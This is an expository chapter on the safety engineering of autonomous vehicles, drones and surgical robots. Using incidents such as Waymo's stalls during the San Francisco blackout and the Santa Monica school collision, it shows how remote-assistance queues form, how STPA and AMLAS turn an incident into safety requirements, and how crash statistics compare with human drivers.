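Waymo's cars had the opposite problem to Cruise's on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

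At about 5 p.m., cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and they waited at junctions for answers. Waymo (2026) told a state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

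Some accounts of the power cut, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and one by the county transport agency, SFCTA (2026), mistakenly report more than 1,500 stalled cars. That figure counts stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one of the stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold, including 53 minutes on a single call.

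Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the company should have done so as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. The suspension did not remove cars that were already stuck, and most of the reports the city received came afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m.

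Remote staff could not simply drive the cars away. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but Waymo had used this only in training. Waymo has not disclosed whether a learned component decides when a car should request confirmation.

#### How a queue forms

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That may be enough on a normal day, when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need help at once.

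Suppose there are 800 cars in the affected area and 30 agents free to help them, and each request takes an agent half a minute. The agents can answer 60 requests a minute. If the cars send more requests than that, a queue forms. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. Apart from the approximate number of cars, these figures are invented.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute if enough agents were free | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
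|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 39 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 145 | 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

In the second row, for example, the queue stops growing when 600 cars are moving, because they make 60 requests a minute and the agents can answer 60. The other 200 cars are stationary, and each waits 200/60, or about 3.3, minutes. Demand is roughly double that in the first row, but each stop lasts almost seven times as long. Avoiding a queue in the third row would take at least 73 agents.

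The real delays could be worse than this. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. He also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that the cars there ask less often. In the example, halving the number of requests would turn the second row into the first. These are sensible fixes for power cuts, but an earthquake could instead cause a surge of requests about blocked roads. If the earthquake also brought down the mobile network, adding agents would not help because the cars could not reach them.

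Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 70 agents are enough. Seven companies answered questions about remote assistance for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, but all refused to disclose how often their cars need it.

Smith also questions whether such a car is fully Level 4, since a Level 4 system has to perform its own fallback. He argues that Level 3 may be a better label if the car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

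### Handing over to a driver

A driver inside the car has only one vehicle to watch, but may have very little time to respond. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing its three occupants. The car had been travelling under driver assistance at 116 km/h (72 mph) towards roadworks that closed the lane.

According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the system warned the driver that their hands were off the wheel roughly eight minutes before it detected an obstacle. It then gave a warning about the obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, braking and steering. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the obstacle warning, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

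At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres a second and needs about 65 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 48 metres before braking, so the warning has to come at least 113 metres, or 3.5 seconds, before the barrier. If the driver needs six seconds to respond, the warning has to come about 260 metres before the barrier.

Xiaomi's timeline does not show whether a learned component recognised the barrier too late. In September 2025 the company recalled more than 116,000 SU7s for a software update, because the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations.

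Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from automation. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or other device. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers asked to take over without any urgency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed around the average would therefore give many drivers too little time. Drivers on a long night journey may be slower still, because people in a simulator know they are in an experiment.

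Taking over the driving takes longer than putting hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. A driver who has been looking elsewhere has to work out where the other vehicles are before choosing between braking and swerving.

Attention also fades as people get used to a system. Researchers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Drivers whose assistance included steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning.

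### Switching to manual surgery

Surgeons are usually better placed than drivers to take over after a fault. A surgeon operating a da Vinci robot is already watching the tissue and controlling every movement, so they don't have to work out what was happening before the fault. The robot can normally hold its instruments still, and an anaesthetist and assistants are beside the patient. The team often has minutes to decide whether to abandon the robot.

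Severe bleeding removes much of that advantage. The surgeon at the console is not scrubbed, and the team may have to release an instrument's grip, withdraw the instruments and move the robot's arms away before anyone can operate by hand. Rehearsing these steps helps, and so does having a surgeon who still regularly performs the operation without a robot.

These advantages come from the surgeon's constant involvement, which a more automated robot would reduce. A surgeon supervising an experimental robot such as SRT-H would be more like a driver supervising a car. Few of today's commercial surgical robots are known to contain learned components, so their record of conversions is little evidence of how well surgeons would catch a learned component's mistakes.

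### Whether human backup makes learned components safe

Companies often present human backup as protection against the mistakes of learned software. Backup can work if the machine detects that it needs help and can wait safely until help arrives. A robotaxi meets both conditions if it is parked off the road and has flagged that it may not be able to pass a fallen branch. When the Cruise car pulled over, it had not detected that it needed help, and it could not have waited safely for help to arrive.

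Koopman argues that a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and might have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. The first claim is convincing, since almost anybody in the driver's seat would have noticed the collision. The second depends on the driver paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not. Remote staff can be attentive and still be wrong. In Austin, an agent's mistaken answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. All seven companies in the Markey investigation said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software did not ignore it in Austin.

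Backup can also become less effective as the machine improves. Suppose a learned detector makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 encounters and the driver corrects nine out of ten. An uncorrected mistake then happens once in 100,000 encounters. If engineers make the detector ten times better and the driver stays as attentive, that rate falls to one in a million. But if the driver comes to trust the system and corrects only half its mistakes, the rate falls to one in 200,000, so the tenfold improvement in the detector only halves the risk.

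The driver and the detector may also fail for the same reason, as a drone's landing sensors can, because darkness, fog and low sun hinder both people and cameras. Engineers therefore can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both fail unless they have measured how well people correct the detector's actual mistakes in the time available.

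## How an incident becomes a safety requirement

People do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes, so engineers also have to keep the machine from repeating them. Because the next dangerous event will differ in its details, engineers have to turn the incident report into a checkable requirement that covers similar events.

Turning an incident into a safety requirement takes seven steps. The first four are to reconstruct the event, name the hazard, find the unsafe command and its causes, and write a requirement for the whole machine. The last three are to allocate part of that requirement to the learned component, turn that part into requirements on data and performance, and choose a test. The Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026 is a good worked example because NHTSA, the NTSB and Waymo have all published accounts of it.

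### Reconstructing the Santa Monica collision

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest account. At about 8:30 a.m. an empty Waymo car, which had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went round the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. She came from the Waymo car's left and had almost cleared its path when it hit her near its right headlight, despite braking. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

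NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the collision, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB instead described a queue of vehicles, which is probably more accurate because it had video from the school and the car. The difference affects the requirement, because a rule about double-parked vehicles would not cover an ordinary queue at a stop sign.

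The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The car may have obeyed the school zone limit, since it could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone. NHTSA is examining whether the car obeyed the posted limits and whether it was cautious enough with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

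Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimates, using a model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The lower speed is a real advantage, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But Waymo compares braking in "this same situation", which presumably includes the same starting speed, so the comparison does not address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school queue.

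NHTSA also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but no answers, so it is not known whether a learned component chose the speed. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

Investigators also need to find out why people and organisations acted as they did. One method is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). The investigator records the responsibilities and actions of each person, organisation or machine involved, the wrong assumptions behind those actions, and the circumstances at the time.

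MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off in 2006 from a runway too short for their aircraft. No part of the aircraft had failed, and an investigator who stopped at the pilots' mistake might have recommended only more training. The CAST analysis also found three other problems, each supporting a requirement for a different organisation: the airline had not passed on a notice about construction work, the airport chart was out of date, and a lone controller was doing two jobs.

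In Santa Monica, a CAST investigator would ask why the 15 mph zone ended before the queue did, and why families were dropping children off on the far side of the street. The answers might lead to cheaper remedies than new software, such as a longer school zone.

### Naming the hazard and the unsafe command

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the counterpart of CAST for systems that have not yet had an accident. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that could be dangerous. Finally, the analyst works out why the system might issue such a command or fail to carry out a safe one.

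In STPA, a hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers can prevent. A suitable hazard for the Santa Monica incident is that the car is moving too fast to stop for a person who may come out from behind an obstruction. "A child behind an SUV" does not qualify, because Waymo does not control where children stand. Reversing the suitable hazard gives a first version of the requirement: the car must be able to stop for a person who may come out from behind an obstruction.

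Under STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it. The car fails to brake for a child in the road.
- The controller gives it in the wrong circumstances. The car brakes hard for nobody, with a lorry close behind.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car brakes only after the child has reached its lane.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car releases its brakes while the child is still in front of it.

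Waymo says the car braked promptly, so the unsafe command was most likely the speed command that came before the braking. The handbook describes an unsafe command by its controller, type of error, command, context and hazard. Here the description would be: "The planner commands 17 mph while the car is passing a queue that could hide children near a school at drop-off time, which leads to the hazard that the car cannot stop in time."

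The analyst then looks for causes in the controller's process model, or its picture of the current situation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer turned off its thrusters because it wrongly registered a landing. According to slides published by INCOSE, the systems engineering association, unfolding the landing legs produced false sensor signals, which the software requirements had not mentioned. The engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Amazon's drones at Pendleton cut their motors in much the same way. Someone who had applied the spacecraft example to a drone could have asked what would happen if the lidar falsely detected the ground.

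Possible causes of the Santa Monica incident include a map that marked the risk as ending with the 15 mph zone, and a predictor that forecast the movements only of people it had already detected. A planner trained on human driving might also have learned to pass queues as fast as human drivers do.

An analysis of the car on the road would not reveal this last cause, which lies in the training data. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers and found that most considered only the operation of the finished system, with just two in their table also covering development. They propose DeepSTPA, which adds data preparation and training to the diagram and also examines the layers inside a neural network.

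An older technique, HAZOP, uses guide words such as "less" and "more" to help a team think of deviations. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) also apply these words to training data in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. An engineer who applies "less" to image collection might check whether there are too few images of children stepping out between cars.

### A limit on speed near blocked views

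To be checkable, the requirement needs numbers. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to respond and then brakes at *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

If a car brakes after a delay of 0.3 seconds and slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 2.3 + 4.1 = 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph (7.6 m/s). From 25 mph (11.2 m/s) it needs 3.4 + 8.9 = 12.3 metres.

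Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres at that rate of braking. The car travelled another 2.3 metres during the delay, so it was about 5.9 metres from the point of impact when it detected the girl. It needed only half a metre more to stop in time.

From 15 mph, the car would have stopped in 5.2 metres, before reaching her. This holds for any delay and braking rate, as long as both are the same at 15 and 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). A car driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at about 21 mph.

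Engineers can also solve the equation for the highest speed from which the car can stop within a given distance:

*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*).

The car can stop within 3 metres from speeds up to 10.5 mph, within 5 metres from up to 14.6 mph, and within 10 metres from up to 22 mph. The system requirement might then be that, near a school at arrival or departure times, the car must be able to stop within 5 metres when passing vehicles that could hide a child.

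Choosing 5 metres is a judgement about which risks to accept. If a child appeared 2 metres ahead, a car travelling at 14.6 mph would still hit them at almost full speed, because it would cover that distance before it began to brake. A lower limit protects more children but delays more journeys. Driving at 14.6 mph instead of 25 mph adds about six seconds along a 100-metre queue, which seems a small delay outside a school. Applying the same limit to every street with parked cars would add more than five minutes to a 5-kilometre trip.

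### Allocating part of the requirement to the learned component

A limit on speed mainly binds the planner, but the planner can respond to a child only if perception detects her. Engineers therefore have to give the detector a requirement of its own. One method for doing so is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York developed. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

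1. Allocate system safety requirements to the learned component.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on the model.
3. Set requirements for the training and test data, and check that the data meet them.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data it has not encountered in training.
6. Check that it still meets the system requirements once it is installed in the machine.

Each stage also produces part of the safety case, a structured argument that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the detector fails on certain images at the fifth stage, engineers may have to return to the second stage to revise the requirement and to the third to collect more data.

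*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the example of a car approaching a crossing to show how a safety requirement is translated into more specific ones. At the first stage, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. At the second stage, the box it draws round a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person, and it must detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements include working across the expected range of lighting and whatever a person's pose.

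Engineers have to take the rest of the machine into account at the first stage. If a radar with conventional software can also stop the car, the requirement for the learned detector can be less strict. Engineers should also consider how people behave when they are the backup, including their tendency to trust automation too much.

The detection range is the first number to set for the school street. The car needs 12.3 metres to stop from 25 mph on a dry road, and 19 metres on a wet one if it can brake at only 4 m/s². A requirement to detect any visible pedestrian within 20 metres would cover both.

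That requirement would not have helped in Santa Monica, where the girl was out of sight until the car was about 6 metres away. The incident better supports a requirement to detect a child who is only partly visible. The car needed another half a metre to stop. At 17 mph it covers that distance in 0.07 seconds, so starting to brake one image earlier might have prevented the impact.

The requirement could therefore be that when any quarter of a pedestrian's body comes into view within 20 metres, the detector must report the person in at least one of the first two images, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. At ten images a second, this leaves 0.1 seconds of the 0.3-second delay for the brakes to respond. The quarter and the 999 are examples, and a maker would have to justify its own figures.

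The data requirements follow from this wording. The training set needs images of children and adults, walking and running, with different parts of their bodies in view, and in rain and low sun. It also needs short image sequences, because single photographs cannot show how soon the detector would report someone. Each child's images all have to go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the detector may score well by recognising a child it was trained on.

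AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before the machine goes into use. The guidance suggests that it may also help with reinforcement learning, but a planner trained that way fits the method less well than a detector does. The component's safety case also assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, so a detector could pass every stage while the car kept driving past school queues at 17 mph.

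### Missed detections over several images

A car needs to detect each pedestrian within a certain time, but engineers often measure how many pedestrians a detector misses in single images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an experimental emergency braking system, sets requirements for both. In single images, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The paper also limits misses over five consecutive images, taken at ten a second.

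If every image were an independent trial, a detector that missed 7% of pedestrians in single images would miss the same person five times in a row with probability

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about once in 600,000 encounters. But successive images are a tenth of a second apart and look much alike. If a dark coat against a dark car causes a miss in one image, it will probably cause a miss in the next. Suppose that after each miss the chance of another is 80%. The probability of five misses in a row is then

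0.07 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.029,

or about once in 35 encounters. The assumption of independence has made the detector look about 17,000 times better than it is.

Assuming that misses are independent could lead engineers to accept a detector that fails the requirement. To keep the chance of missing a child in both of the first two images below 1 in 1,000, they would allow a miss rate of about 3.2% per image, since 0.032² is about 0.001. But if a miss in the first image has an 80% chance of being repeated in the second, that detector would fail to report about 26 children in 1,000, or 26 times the limit. Counting complete encounters avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about how one image relates to the next.

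### Choosing a test

Before testing the detector, engineers have to check that the requirement is adequate. The AMLAS guidance suggests expert review, or a simulation of a system that exactly meets the requirement. Here, engineers could simulate a car that keeps to the speed limit and always reports a child in the second image. If that car still hits too many simulated children, the requirement is too weak.

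Engineers can then test the real car on a closed track, with a child-sized dummy that comes out from between parked vehicles. The test should vary the gap, the dummy's speed and clothing, the light and the height of the parked vehicles. Otherwise, a car that had learned to slow down only behind a Suburban could pass a test that just reproduced the Santa Monica collision. Engineers would also check the driving logs for how fast the cars pass real school queues, including the many times when no child runs out.

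ISO 21448, the standard on hazards without a malfunction, gives engineers a way to sort the scenarios they have to test. Its subject is known as SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality. Scenarios fall into four groups, according to whether engineers know of them and whether the machine handles them safely:

- Known and safe: a child walks across an open road and the car stops.
- Known and unsafe: a child runs out from a queue and the car cannot stop in time.
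- Unknown and unsafe: a situation that nobody has thought of, and in which the car would hurt someone.
- Unknown and safe: a situation that nobody has thought of, but that the car would handle.

Engineers try to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. They address the known ones by redesigning the machine or narrowing its operational design domain, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They often first learn of an unsafe scenario from an incident, but some companies knew of the danger beforehand. Uber's test operators had encountered people crossing mid-block before the fatal crash in Tempe. A child running out between vehicles is also a familiar danger, so the open question about the Santa Monica incident is how much risk Waymo had decided to accept.

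SOTIF does not specify the 5 metres or the 999 encounters in 1,000. Bensalem and colleagues complain that standards and guidelines give high-level principles but leave concrete methods open to interpretation.

### Requirements that ten incidents support

The table applies the same reasoning to ten incidents. "Strong" means that the public record shows what went wrong and that meeting the requirement would very probably have prevented the incident or reduced the harm. The third column also notes what is known about whether the part was learned.

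| Incident | Requirement it supports | Part it binds | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Keep an object's past positions when its label changes | Tracker; hand-written rules | Strong: the NTSB published a detailed timeline |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | After hitting a person or an unidentified object, stay still until somebody has checked the scene | Fallback; not known if learned | Strong: Exponent reconstructed the second movement |
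| TruDi curette recall, 2023 | After every software change, check the displayed tip of each instrument against a measured position | Tracking and display; no learned part identified | Strong for the display error, weak for any link to injuries |
| Amazon, Pendleton, December 2024 | Do not cut the motors on the evidence of one kind of sensor | Landing logic and sensors; not known if learned | Strong: two crashes and an NTSB probable cause |
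| Amazon, Tolleson, 2025 | Do not launch along a route after an unexplained loss of contact there | Flight operations; no learned part needed | Strong for the second collision, none for the first |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Put staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of its way | Planner; the predictions it used were probably learned | Strong for the fault in the recall, weak for later violations |
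| Waymo, Austin, 12 January 2026 | Do not let one remote answer release a car that has stopped for a school bus | Remote assistance and planner; not known if learned | Moderate: a clear sequence, but only a preliminary account |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Be able to stop within 5 metres when passing vehicles that could hide a child near a school | Planner; not known if learned | Moderate: the arithmetic fits, but the cause is still open |
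| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Stop before water that may be too deep, whatever the speed limit | Planner; not known if learned | Strong for the behaviour, weak for how certain the car must be |
| Waymo, closed freeways, 2026 | Slow down on detecting a possible construction zone | Perception and planner; not known if learned | Moderate: many entries, but it is unclear which part failed |

No maker or investigator has confirmed in any of the ten cases that the failed part was trained with machine learning, so allocation, or assigning a requirement to a specific part, is the hardest step for outsiders. They can write a requirement for the whole machine from the public record, but often cannot tell whether to change the detector, the planner or the training data.

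Inside a company, it is hard to keep the steps connected. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues consider specifying traceable requirements one of the most significant challenges in making machine learning safe. If engineers can trace each test back through the data requirement to the hazard, they know which tests to revise when an incident shows that a number was wrong.

### Patching, hindsight and unknown scenarios

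Critics can object that deriving requirements from single incidents leads an organisation to fix symptoms and keep having the same accident, which the MIT course material calls a "whack a mole" game. Waymo's continuing school bus violations and Amazon's second cable strike partly support this objection.

It is best to write a requirement that covers the underlying hazard rather than just the event. After the Tempe crash, that meant requiring the system to keep an object's track when its label changes. This protects anyone the system has trouble classifying, including people unlike those in its training data, whereas training the classifier on more people pushing bicycles would have mainly addressed that one case. For delivery drones, the same reasoning favours requiring two kinds of landing sensor over a lidar filter that works in rain.

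Broad requirements have drawbacks, as the extra five minutes on a 5-kilometre trip shows. Engineers can compare candidate requirements by running them on old driving logs and counting the known incidents each would have prevented and the ordinary journeys it would have disrupted. A company also has to ask why its tests did not find the fault. If it leaves the tests unchanged, even a well-written requirement will do little to prevent a different kind of failure.

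Hindsight is a subtler problem. Dekker points out in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators nearly always know more about an accident than the people involved did. According to the MIT material, investigators should work out why an action made sense at the time. Part of this is easier with software, because engineers can replay a car's recorded sensor data, unlike a pilot's memory, and examine what the car had detected at each moment.

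However, replaying an incident does not remove hindsight bias from the choice of requirement. The calculation that 15 mph would have been slow enough in Santa Monica depends on the distance at which the girl happened to appear. Had she been two metres closer, 15 mph would have seemed too fast. Engineers can reduce this bias by setting the limit from many recorded trips past schools, most of which ended without incident. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone. Engineers would need figures like this, but Waymo's answer is not public.

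Some dangerous scenarios will remain unknown whatever method is used. The AMLAS guidance says that a credible set of requirements for an open environment is very hard to write, "let alone complete". STPA helps because the analyst starts from the machine's commands, which are far fewer than the situations it could meet. Before the Cruise crash, an analyst could have asked when the command to pull over would be dangerous, and one answer is when somebody is lying under the car. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for causes so that reviewers can look for gaps. However, the review can only be as complete as the diagram of the system, and a team that leaves remote staff out of the diagram will not consider that they might give wrong answers.

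Engineers can roughly estimate the chance that the next unsafe event will be of a kind they have not seen before. If a fleet has recorded 200 unsafe events, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 30/200, or 15%. This Good–Turing estimate works only if the company notices its unsafe events and sorts them sensibly. It also goes out of date when the cars move to a new city or receive new software, because either change can cause kinds of event that could not have happened before.

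## Showing that a requirement is met, and still met after an update

A maker can show that a machine meets a safety requirement by counting failures in use, by comparing its record with that of human drivers, or by testing it before release. This evidence applies to the version of the software it was collected on, so each update weakens it.

### How far a machine must go without a failure

The simplest evidence that a failure is rare is a long run without one. Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of covering *n* miles without a failure is then e^(−*rn*). If engineers accept a chance α that a clean run was only luck, they set e^(−*rn*) equal to α and get

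*n* = ln(1/α) ÷ *r*.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is almost exactly 3, so the distance is three divided by the rate.

Kalra and Paddock applied an equivalent formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. When the report came out, the test fleet of Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

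A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, engineers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

The same formula works for flights, operations and encounters with a particular hazard.

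| Claim, at 95% confidence | Amount needed without an event |
|---|---|
| A car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| A drone has a given fault less than once in 100,000 flights | 300,000 flights |
| An aircraft fails less than once in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |
| A surgical robot has fewer than 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations | 97,000 operations |
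| A car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters |

Amazon made more than 5,000 test flights before it resumed deliveries in 2025. If a particular fault never appeared in those flights, they support a claim that it occurs less than once in about 1,700 flights. He et al. give one failure in a billion flight hours as a threshold for large-scale use of aircraft. If Amazon flew 1,000 ten-minute flights a day from each of its six proposed sites in Florida, it would need about 8,200 years to show by flying alone that its drones meet that threshold.

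Engineers need the exact version of the formula, *n* = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − *r*), when there are very few trials, such as the eight gallbladder trials of the experimental robot SRT-H.

Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that two pairs of aerospace researchers (Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini) reached similar conclusions almost 25 years before RAND. Koopman had called the RAND paper dated because researchers have since explored many limits of such calculations. Ladkin replied that neither the questions nor the arithmetic had aged. Both can be right, because the arithmetic still holds but assumes a constant failure rate, which a fleet that changes its software every few weeks may not have.

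### Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in RAND's example. Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same areas and counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

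The last figure comes from about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, the reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which is hard to explain by chance.

The reduction varies with the type of crash, as Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury show.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
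|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because the driver behind causes many of them.

#### Independent checks

For years, Waymo's own researchers produced almost all of these comparisons. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defender of Waymo's record conceded that outside analysis would be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton".

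The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers in the same places. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excluded the scrapes that only robotaxi companies have to report. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

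Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. Results for cyclists were also inconclusive, with only three crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, based on two crashes.

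IIHS worked independently but used Waymo's mileage figures. Insurance claims are a different kind of check, because claimants have their own reasons to file. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones, so modern safety equipment in Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

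#### What the studies say about deaths

None of these comparisons shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance on those roads. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

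At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It counts about three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal. If none were, that would be strong evidence of an improvement over human drivers. Three fatal crashes would be weaker evidence, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

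*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that earlier estimates of the required mileage used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are so few fatal crashes. It proposes a method for counts from zero to ten.

#### Disputes about the benchmark

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo raises the police count by about half to allow for unreported injuries. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS covers the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's own rate in the city is below both benchmarks. It is 0.67, about half the IIHS figure, even though it includes injuries that nobody reported to the police.

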